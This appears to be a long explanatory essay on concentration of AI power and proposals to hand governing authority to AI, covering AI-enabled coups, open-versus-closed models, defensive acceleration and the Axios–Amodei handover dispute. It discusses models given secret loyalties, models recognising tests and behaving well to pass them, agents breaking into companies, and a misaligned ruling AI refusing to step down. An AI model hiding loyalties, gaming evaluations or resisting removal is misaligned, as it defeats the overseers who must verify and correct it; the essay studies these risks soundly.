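Few organisations can pay for the data centres that train and run the most capable models. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to Bloomberg figures reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta's is over $800 billion. The money already spent is also large, and *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put the expected addition for 2026 alone at $745 billion.

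The $3 trillion is a rough total because, as Stanciuc notes, each company reports its commitments differently, some leases run for 30 years, and part of the money is not for data centres. The spending has also pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than they bring in. The research firm Gartner warns that much of the investment may never pay off. The figures are good evidence that newcomers face a high barrier, but weaker evidence that the established companies are secure.

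Keeping close behind the leading AI developers costs much less than being one of them. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) points out that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 cost only about $6 million to train, although it was close to the best models of its time. That figure covers only the final training run, but many companies and most governments could afford several times as much.

Anyone can copy a model's weights almost for free, but running each copy takes computing power. A company with a million chips therefore has a far larger AI workforce than a person with one chip, even if both use the same model.

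Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that general AI would make money more powerful. Rich people and companies struggle to buy talent, because it is rare and hard to recognise, and because many talented people care more about their work than their pay. These obstacles would disappear if a company could use an AI to do research and copy it as often as it liked. Newcomers could no longer beat established companies by being cleverer, so the people who were rich when such AI arrived would keep their advantage permanently.

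### The intelligence curse

Workers have influence because other people need them. A strike hurts an employer who cannot replace the strikers, and a government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for what happens when AI removes these incentives.

Drago and Laine expect AI to replace junior staff in large office-based companies first. In their example, a new AI system does a junior employee's tasks 20% faster and 10% better, for $10,000 a year. A cautious company first stops hiring juniors. As the systems improve, it needs fewer people at each more senior level, and a recession or a bad quarter prompts layoffs. Companies that keep their staff lose business to competitors that cut jobs. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and high costs could slow this down, and that jobs depending on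 trust or prestige may last longer.

The term "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse". Countries that live off oil or minerals often serve ordinary citizens worse than countries with mixed economies, because their rulers don't depend on taxpayers for money. Company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine say the intelligence curse will be taking hold when rich countries' budgets look more like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's. They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse, because AI does not run out and could also replace soldiers and officials.

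The record of oil states is mixed, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Norway put its oil money into a fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen, but it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil.

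Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers in such states set policy according to the threats they see to their own survival. If they are right, people need some way to threaten a ruler's position, but it doesn't have to come from their work. Pensioners do little paid work, for example, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. The intelligence curse should therefore be weakest where elections can still remove a government. Where they can't, much depends on whether the army and police would act against the public.

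### Coups with few accomplices

Anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 95% chance of cooperating, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.6%. With five people, it is 77%.

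Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let fewer people carry out a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside a frontier lab could give a model a secret loyalty, which would spread as the army and civil service adopted the model. A small group could also keep exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking or weapons design. A plot might combine these methods.

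Unlike human staff, copies of the same AI model will probably all make the same choice. Each officer in a human plot might refuse to take part, but if one copy of a model goes along with it, the rest may too. This can also work against the plotters, since a model that reliably refused to help with a coup would refuse in every office where it worked. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse, check them for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent bodies.

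Relying on a model's refusals is risky because whoever controls its training can usually remove them. A search for secret loyalties may also fail if the model detects that it is being tested.

Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI armies would make coups easier overall. Fewer people would have to agree to an order, but software can enforce permissions more strictly than military custom does. If a drone needed approval from both the defence ministry and a court before it could fire in its own country, a rebellious general would have to change its software rather than persuade soldiers to break the rule. The safeguard would therefore depend on controlling who can change the software.

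Better alignment reduces the risk of losing control of AI, but it also makes AI more reliable for people plotting a coup. The agents that broke into companies during tests in 2026 would have been unreliable for this purpose. Plotters who used such agents anyway would have to trust them with weapons while letting few people supervise them, so the coup attempt could end with the AI in charge instead of the plotters.

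### Whether a lead would grow

A group could also gain power without a coup if recursive self-improvement made its AI advance much faster than everyone else's. *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. That would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The note also lists less dramatic possibilities, such as bottlenecks that slow progress or competitors who soon catch up.

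Competitors could stay the same number of months behind the leading AI developers and still fall much further behind in capability. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open-weight models can complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. The report puts the tasks closed models can complete at 1.74 times as long, which corresponds to their task length doubling every 5.5 months. If AI research sped up until that length doubled every month, the same lag would mean closed models could complete tasks 21 times as long.

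A lab's lead can also shrink when researchers change employers, spies steal models, or rivals learn from a product on sale. The lab could keep its best model private to stop rivals from learning from it, but it would then lose sales that help pay for its chips. A government-funded project would be most likely to keep its lead, because it would not need customers.

### The case that competition is enough

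No single company dominates AI today. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantial providers of closed models and a much more crowded market for open ones. In a ranking from 1 September that Mozilla reproduces, the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much.

Mozilla concludes that open models have caught up on capability and price. It compares the present to the early web, when, in its account, one company tried to own the main way of accessing the web and an open community prevented it. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and was part of that community, so it is not a neutral judge, but other measurements also show that open models are only fairly briefly behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January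 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot see. Such comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can use, which excludes internal models like the OpenAI model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. If a lab uses its best model privately for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months means an actual lag of seven.

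The future of the lag is also uncertain. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull away by training directly on user feedback, and treats revenue as the source of further investment. Closed labs have an advantage in both feedback and revenue, because the developer of an open-weight model can normally neither charge for downloaded copies nor see how people use them.

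Four sellers are probably enough to prevent monopoly prices, and competition is a good answer to the fear that one company will own AI. But people plotting to seize power need secrecy and a temporary lead, and a price war between labs removes neither. Competition also doesn't protect against the intelligence curse, in which most people lose their bargaining power, because it pushes companies to replace their staff.

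### Few controllers or many

The main danger of letting a few people control the most capable AI is tyranny, but if many people control it, more of them may misuse it, and developers may neglect safety to stay ahead of one another.

If nobody can stop an attacker, the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of groups that control a powerful system. Suppose each group has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With five groups, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.5%. With 1,000 groups, it is about 63%. But if the other groups could usually stop an attacker, having many controllers might be safer than having a few. The dilemma is therefore worst when attacking is easier than defending.

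One recent result favours attackers. According to an October 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix reveals the flaw it repairs, so attackers can exploit that flaw on any computer that has not yet been updated. Mozilla could reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

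Most of the proposed answers accept one side of the dilemma and try to make it less dangerous:

| Proposal | Who would control the most capable AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One national project | A government and its contractors | Insiders seize power |
| One international project | A coalition of governments | The coalition dominates everyone outside it |
| Several rival companies | A handful of firms | They neglect safety in order to win |
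| AI for everyone | Nearly everybody | Misuse, or a developer who keeps the best system |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Misuse that nobody can undo |
| Defensive acceleration | Many people, with better protection from one another | The protection arrives too late |

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project closely tied to the US government with several competing projects. A single project would have no Western rivals to race against. It would also be harder to steal from, because fewer security systems could fail and the government could help protect it.

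Both advantages are smaller than they look. Regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them, and competition sometimes improves safety, for example when companies look for faults in one another's systems. A single project would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than separate projects would. Forethought adds that China might respond by merging its own efforts and trying harder to steal the project's results, so the effect on rivalry between states is unclear.

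Merging the projects would more clearly concentrate power. It would remove the outside experts best able to notice a secret loyalty or expose other wrongdoing. The merged project would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. The project would also be less independent of the government, leaving fewer separate centres of power.

A careful design could restore some checks. The project could train the models and let many companies adapt and sell them, and the law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a government can repeal a rule it finds inconvenient, whereas a company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good. It is very uncertain about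 this, but says readers should not be confident of the opposite.

An international project would divide control among governments. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposed that a multilateral network of laboratories do the research on safe and defensive AI. No single site or government in such a network would hold everything. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the case for a joint project and sketches a preferred version.

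One design that Forethought researchers have discussed, the "Intelsat model", would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a scientific project. Intelsat was a group of countries, led by the United States, that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. Members' votes depended largely on how much they had invested. A similar arrangement might persuade the United States to join an AGI project, because the country would keep most of the influence. But investment-based voting would give poor countries little protection, and countries outside the coalition would have no vote.

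### Spreading AI widely

"Democratising AI" can mean giving many people access to AI, or putting a democratic government or a popular vote in charge of a single AI. Dickens (2026) draws this distinction in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He prefers wide access, because a single AI that did what the majority wanted could force everyone else to comply. He expects people to keep their civil liberties after superintelligence only if its controllers allow it, so he wants many controllers.

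The distinction also shows a weakness in democratic control of a single system. Voters can dismiss a government today partly because officials, soldiers and judges will stop working for it once it loses. A government whose superintelligence did all that work could stay in power without them. Voters might then have no way to remove it, even though they had elected it.

Wide access has its own problem, which is that someone must build a superintelligence first and then choose to share it. Dickens's way round this is to proceed in small steps:

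1. Everyone gets a personal AI assistant that is capable but not superintelligent.
2. A developer makes a slightly better one, with an improvement small enough that the new AI could not defeat all the existing ones combined.
3. Everyone gets the new AI, and the process repeats.

A developer that kept the new AI for itself would risk an unwinnable conflict with the rest of the world. Dickens gives this approach only a 1% to 10% chance of working and does not expect it to help if attacking is easier than defending. The approach would also need a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips, and a way to shut down any country's data centres. A treaty to pause AI development would need much the same measures, and Dickens thinks a pause would be safer.

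The plan would also have to equalise computing power. A billion people with identical assistants would not be equals if one person could run ten million copies. Dickens warns that even if the plan worked for humans, it would leave out farm animals and any other beings unable to assert their rights. Many superintelligences with different goals might also threaten or fight one another, and cause great suffering.

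Open weights already give people a partial form of wide access. People can run a model without the developer's permission, and nobody can later cut them off. This protects them from a company that raises prices or a government that bans a service. It offers less protection against a group with a better private model and far more chips. This access also depends on a few developers continuing to release their work. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. If the developers stopped publishing new weights, users could keep and adapt the old models but would struggle to build their successors.

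### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make it safer for many people to have powerful technology. His proposal, "d/acc" (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially those that do not rely on a central authority.

Buterin illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, and public buildings filter their air. People carry devices that detect the new virus, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when their device sounds an alarm and stay home if infected, which is enough to end the outbreak without compulsory measures.

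He argues that leaving out any part of the idea causes trouble. Spreading technology without strengthening defence risks disaster, or a protector taking permanent control. Centralised defence fails if the central authority is the source of the danger. He also thinks slowing technology down can work only for a time, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

Drago and Laine recommend a similar programme and add a political reason for it. Fear of AI disasters drives the demand for central control, so better defences would weaken the case for giving a few people that control. They would also build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, and strengthen democratic institutions before the economic pressure on them grows.

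The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that defenses may spread too slowly. Better vaccines, air filters and secure software could take decades, while in 2025 some people in AI safety expected AGI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. The Firefox result supports the objection on a small scale, because the attacks came first even though repairs existed.

In reply, he proposes adding legal liability for harm, both for AI users and for the companies that develop or supply the AI. He also suggests making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Under that rule, Hugging Face would have been partly liable if OpenAI's agents had gone on to cause a catastrophe from its servers. This seems harsh on a victim, but it would give every company a strong reason to secure its computers.

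If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. This would give those bodies great power, so he proposes that the same signatures work for every chip. The bodies could then stop all industrial AI, but could not choose whose AI kept running. The scheme would also have to cover military chips. Buterin considers armed forces the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt their own from any safety law.

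## Handing authority over to AI

An obedient AI is only as safe as the people who give it orders. One way to remove the danger of bad orders would be to let the AI govern by its own judgement. But even if engineers solved alignment and people could trust a superintelligence, they would still have to decide whether to let it rule.

### What counts as handover

In a handover, people give AI lasting authority on purpose. A company that lets an AI write its software has only automated a task, because it still decides what software it wants and can stop using the AI at any time. A minister who reads an AI's advice still makes the decision, although in practice she may come to depend on advice she never rejects.

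| Arrangement | Example | Who chooses the aim | How people get the decision back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | An AI drives a taxi | The passenger, within the law | They hire a human driver |
| Advice | An AI proposes a budget and parliament votes on it | Parliament | They never gave it up |
| Dependence | Parliament passes every budget the AI proposes, because nobody else can write one | Parliament in law, the AI in practice | They relearn how to write budgets |
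| Handover | A constitution gives the budget to the AI permanently | The AI, or whoever wrote its instructions | Perhaps they cannot |

In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes the most complete form of handover, in which a godlike AI directs civilisation while people live comfortably. She finds few concrete accounts of how this would work. The most concrete she knows of is *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community.

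Supporters of handover want humanity to survive. Teslo distinguishes them from a smaller group, often called successionists, who would accept human extinction if something better took our place. She quotes Elon Musk, who described superintelligence spreading to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader", by which he meant humanity.

### Losing authority without deciding to

People could also lose authority without agreeing to give it up, and without any AI seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how. Governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people vote, sue and protest, but also because these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, states need soldiers and taxpayers, and culture needs human writers and audiences. Each time an AI replaces a person in one of these roles, the incentive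 to serve people weakens slightly.

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" covers the economic part of this process. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy, culture and government affect one another. Companies that earn most of their money from AI labour can spend some of it on lobbying for laws that favour AI, and AI-written media can make those laws popular. The government that people hope will correct the economy may therefore change too.

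Each step in handing authority to AI can be sensible on its own. Suppose a welfare office's AI decides 99% of claims correctly, but when officials overrule it, they are right only 40% of the time. A good manager would tell them to stop overruling it. Ten years later, the office may have nobody left who can tell whether the AI's decisions are still correct.

In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) warns that elections alone would not prevent this. He argues that people could still vote regularly but have little power if their government no longer needed their labour, taxes or consent. Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, but the essay gives his own views.

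One of his proposals is that whenever an AI takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders, someone should be able to trace it to a responsible human or human-controlled organisation. This would show whom to sue or punish, but it would not ensure that the responsible person had understood the decision. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks people will lose this understanding. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying his biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

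The frontier labs may be the first organisations where this happens. Anthropic said Claude already wrote over 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants governments to receive reports on how much of this work the labs have automated. Such reports could reveal growing dependence on AI while people still know how to do the work themselves.

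### The argument from competence

Scott Alexander defended deliberate handover in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). He treats the state as a service provider, and argues that people may automate services. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The state's purpose is to provide services, such as security, courts and health care.
2. People may automate a service if a machine provides it better.
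3. An aligned superintelligence would provide the state's services better than people do.
4. Therefore people may let it govern.

Supporters of handing authority over to AI often compare it to adopting self-driving cars. They say people should drive much less, or not at all, once statistics show that computers drive more safely. Madison Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reports that supporters extend this reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters. If an AI could demonstrably do these things better than any person, they would consider refusing it control irrational, or even unethical.

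The argument has some force because people already give up direct control to get more competent decisions. Voters, for example, do not set interest rates or decide criminal appeals. Human governments have also started wars and caused famines that a more capable ruler might have avoided.

The first premise is the weakest. A state provides services, but it also decides which services to provide, who pays for them and what to forbid, and it can use force against people who disagree. Customers of a bad phone company can switch to another, which gives the company a reason to improve, but people living under an AI that governed the whole world could not switch to another government.

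### From limited guardian to "God"

Alexander describes five versions of handover, ranging from a limited guardian to one he calls "God". A limited guardian might prevent anyone from releasing an engineered plague but leave taxes, schools and most laws to people. In the "God" version, people first build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned. Alexander would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Its only instruction would be to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo believes he favours this version, but she isn't certain she has understood him correctly.

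The two extremes differ less than they seem to. To reliably stop engineered plagues, a guardian would have to be able to stop a government from making one, so it would need to be stronger than any army. It might also have to inspect laboratories, read private messages and intervene in wars. With that much power, it could do almost everything the "God" version could, and only its own restraint would prevent it.

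Other limits could make handover a smaller step. People could give an AI authority over only one subject, require a human vote before its aims changed, or end its mandate after ten years unless voters renewed it. Such an AI would be more like a central bank than an all-powerful ruler, provided that it gave up its power when the mandate ended.

### When people disagree about ends

The comparison with cars works because nearly everyone agrees on the aim, which is to get passengers where they want to go without a crash. Accident records show whether people or computers do this better. In politics, people often disagree about the aim.

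Suppose a health service can afford only one of three programmes. The first would give 100 children with a rare disease 50 more years of life each. The second would give 20,000 very old people another six months each. The third would free 100,000 people from chronic pain but would not lengthen any lives. The second adds 10,000 years of life and the first only 5,000, but many people would still choose the children. Even if an AI forecast all these results perfectly, that would not settle which programme is best, because people disagree about how to compare a child's years with an old person's, or extra years of life with relief from pain.

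The AI could try to follow the public's wishes, but these may not give an answer either. Imagine three groups of voters of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Children | Old people | Pain relief |
| B | Old people | Pain relief | Children |
| C | Pain relief | Children | Old people |

Two thirds of these voters prefer helping the children to helping the old, two thirds prefer helping the old to relieving pain, and two thirds prefer relieving pain to helping the children. Whichever programme the AI picks, two thirds of the voters would have preferred the same alternative. Political scientists call this Condorcet's paradox.

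A parliament faces the same problem and might not choose any better, but the losing side can campaign, make alliances and try to reverse the decision after the next election. If an AI had lasting authority, the losing side could only try to persuade it.

Supporters can reply that many political disagreements are really about facts. People who argue over a minimum wage might agree if they knew how many jobs it would eliminate. A superintelligence could settle such questions, and perhaps help people find compromises they had missed. But this might not resolve every dispute. The voters in the health service example disagree even though they know all the facts.

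A supporter could also propose that people choose the goals and the AI decides only how to achieve them. This would give the AI much less authority than the "God" version, but even then goals and methods are hard to separate. The quickest way to build a hospital may be to demolish a neighbourhood, and whether that is acceptable is again a question about goals. The competence argument is therefore a good one for automating much of the state's administration, but a weak one for letting an AI choose the state's purpose.

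### Whether anyone could verify benevolence

Alexander prefers the "God" version only if people have first satisfied themselves that the AI is aligned. Teslo doubts that they could ever establish this. If she is right, nobody will ever be able to follow his advice, even if he is right about what to do with an aligned AI.

The economist Markus Brunnermeier gives a theoretical reason for the same doubt in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026). Economists have long studied cases in which one person knows something another does not, such as a seller who knows that a car is faulty. The buyer would understand the fault if told about it. Brunnermeier argues that AI agents may think in concepts that people do not have, so that no explanation would help. He calls this "asymmetric understanding", and it would leave people unable to fully specify an agent's goals or check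 them from outside.

His paper is about financial markets and does not test any AI models. Researchers may also get better at translating a model's internal activity into human terms. But existing tests have the problem he describes, because recent models often detect that they may be in a test.

Passing a test is weak evidence that an AI is aligned if a misaligned AI would usually recognise the test and behave well. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that an AI is aligned. An aligned AI would always pass the test, and a misaligned one would pass 90% of the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it is aligned rises only to 53%. Passing 20 independent tests like this would raise it to 89%. But if a misaligned AI could recognise every test and behave well, passing any number of them would leave the chance at 50%.

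Supporters can rightly answer that nobody can verify the benevolence of human rulers either, and that some trusted leaders have become tyrants. But people have never had to rely on benevolence alone, because human rulers need others to carry out their orders, can lose elections, and eventually die. A ruling superintelligence might have none of these limits, so much more would depend on getting the first choice right.

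### Whether people could take authority back

An error matters less if people can correct it. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of governing somewhat better than people, a gain of 1 point a year, and a 10% chance of governing much worse, a loss of 10 points a year. If the handover is permanent, the expected result over a century is a loss of 10 points. If people could recognise a bad AI and remove it after one year, the expected result would be a gain of 89 points.

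An aligned AI would presumably give up its authority if people asked, but people would most need to remove an AI that had turned out to be misaligned, and that AI might refuse. Because an AI's promise to step down would be only as reliable as its alignment, people would need a way to remove it without its cooperation, such as control over its power supply. A superintelligence that ran the army and the electricity grid could probably defeat such measures.

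People might also lose the ability to govern themselves. After 50 years of AI rule, there might be no living person who had run a ministry or negotiated a treaty, and a society might keep a mediocre AI ruler only because it had nothing to replace it with. Brunnermeier recommends dividing financial markets so that part of the system could still run under human control, and giving central banks simpler rules. A government could similarly keep some departments run entirely by people, even if they worked less well.

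A permanent handover would also bind people who had no part in the decision, including those not yet born. They could not undo it the way a parliament can repeal a law its predecessors passed. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come into such an arrangement.

### The value of self-government

Some people would object to handing authority over to an AI even if it were certain to govern well and to step down on request. They think self-government is valuable in itself, even when it produces worse decisions.

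Amodei is one of them. In the statement that Castro quotes, he wrote that people should "never" give up legitimacy or self-determination to gain efficiency or security. He compared the choice to old arguments for autocracy, arguing that even if a dictator decided faster than a parliament, speed would not justify giving up self-determination. Similarly, many people under colonial rule would want independence even if foreign officials ran the schools and hospitals well.

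Jack Despain Zhou's essay *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) connects handing authority over to AI with smaller losses. The title seems to combine "God" and "Claude". Zhou sat through a talk whose slides were full of words that Claude had evidently written. He also watched a friend use Claude to set a new record for finishing the video game *Pokémon Blue*, which the friend had never played for speed. He says he had the same feeling both times as when he read Alexander's instruction to the godlike AI.

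The record is a good example because the result was better than any person's by the usual measure. If something was missing, it was the part a person would have played in achieving it. Self-government may be valuable in a similar way. Citizens who argue, vote and live with the consequences do something together that they would not do if an AI delivered the same laws.

Supporters of handover can object that self-government has drawbacks, and that other people often bear them. People dying in an epidemic that a human government managed badly would get little comfort from having governed themselves. An individual voter in a large country also has almost no influence. If an AI could save millions of lives each year, it seems too strong to say that we should never hand over authority.

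The objection is reasonable, but self-government still has some value. Each citizen's vote has little effect, but it counts as much as anyone else's, whereas under a ruling AI nobody's vote would matter. An AI's competence cannot settle how much worse people's decisions would have to be to justify a handover, because that is a question about ends.

### The "silent consensus"

Many people who expect handover do not want it. One employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. His greatest fear was that everyone would die.

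Ball called this attitude the "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard in October. He adapted the lecture into an essay the following month, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), again writing for himself and not for OpenAI. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry largely accept a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments, because they think it is inevitable rather than good.

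Ball said he despises this consensus and that its supporters have overestimated how fast AI will displace people. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he argued, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is now. He wants people to use AI to expand their abilities.

The labour market provides useful but early evidence about speed. Agents that can do a day's skilled work are very new, and companies take years to reorganise. Slow progress towards an outcome also does not show that people will avoid it. Ball acknowledged that he might be wrong. He said that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many of liberalism's basic principles might have to be abandoned.

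### Whether critics have an alternative

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that handover is a bad outcome but thinks most of its critics have nothing better to offer. He thinks every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. He says most AI companies know handover is unpopular and not a real solution, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that someone, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the rest.

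Competition is one reason to expect instability. Imagine two rival countries with equally capable AI. One requires its ministers to approve every important decision, which takes a day. The other lets its AI decide in a minute. In a crisis the first country is at a disadvantage, and its leaders will feel pressure to stop requiring the ministers' approval. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon and makes a similar point about organisations. Whatever their original goals, roon says, organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI, because those that do have been the most successful.

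One alternative is that people keep command of obedient AI, but this brings back the danger that a few of them will use it to rule the rest. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests another, in which people use aligned AIs to monitor other AIs and keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. He thinks that on the present path this would fail and people would quickly lose control. It would also require a limit on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set one. OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence is an attempt at something similar.

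Mowshowitz has not proved that every alternative would collapse. He relies on his own judgement of the proposals he has seen, and an unstable arrangement can last a long time if people keep repairing it, as they do with democracies. His argument is still a problem for anyone who wants both superintelligence and lasting human control, though not for people who would rather not build superintelligence at all. Those who want both need to explain what would keep people in charge once involving them became a disadvantage.

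### The Axios report and Amodei's denial

The dispute became national news on 25 November 2026, when the news site Axios published Mills's article. Her unnamed sources said it was common inside Anthropic to think that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Some employees had reached a consensus that people will safely hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. The headline's reference to "surrendering human free will" came from critics, who told Axios that the view would lead there.

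Mills also quoted two of Anthropic's competitors. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. According to Castro, Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* event that month.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). He distinguished this from letting AI complete a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he considers such automation clearly desirable in many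 cases. But he said that society might need to slow some uses to protect jobs, and to limit how far AI develops more powerful AI on its own.

He then accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, agreed about the slogans. The accusation is partly fair, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that work for long periods without supervision. But both sides had commercial reasons to join the argument. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and some AI leaders privately worried that talk of handover was feeding a backlash against the industry.

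The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Mills had listed four, and most of them do not amount to handover:

| Amodei's earlier remark | What the AI would control | Whether this is handover |
|---|---|---|
| People will want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI (February 2026) | Particular tasks, though important ones | No, if people set the rules and can withdraw the task |
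| Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first (February 2026) | The use of force, for a human government | Not by itself, though it removes soldiers who could refuse orders |
| AI systems may lead research and give orders to human scientists (2024) | Work in a laboratory | No, because it is not authority over society |
| AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward (2024) | Much of the economy | Yes, if the arrangement were lasting |

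Amodei offered the last idea as one possible future economy, and said that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Axios also cited an old Anthropic slide that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that the company fully approved it or that it expressed Amodei's own view.

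In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have supported it much more explicitly. Mowshowitz, by contrast, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. He also considers the Axios framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses a coding agent gives some decisions to an AI.

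The remarks that Mills lists support Mowshowitz more than Williams. They show that Amodei would automate a great deal, including some decisions about life and death, but not that he has argued for permanent rule by AI. However, his denial and the Axios report could both be accurate, because the denial was about his own opinions and the report was mostly about his employees. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has also rejected the silent consensus, so the company's staff do not all agree. Axios stands by its report, but outsiders cannot check what unnamed employees say in private.

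Garrison Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that Amodei's promise of democratic control comes too late, because a democratic process would start with the question of whether to build such AI at all.

### How many people support handover

Nobody has measured support for handover among AI researchers. According to Williams, Teslo estimated that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports it and that support is higher inside the companies. Ball told Axios that the view he calls the silent consensus is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles. Williams describes handover as mainstream in effective altruism, a movement with considerable influence on AI safety. All three are informal impressions from critics of handover, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay.

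The estimates may also combine people with very different opinions. The lab employee who spoke to Teslo expected handover and preferred it to extinction, but it was not the outcome he wanted. He might count as a supporter in a survey about which outcomes people would accept, but as an opponent in one about which outcome they would choose.

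## Who has the right to decide

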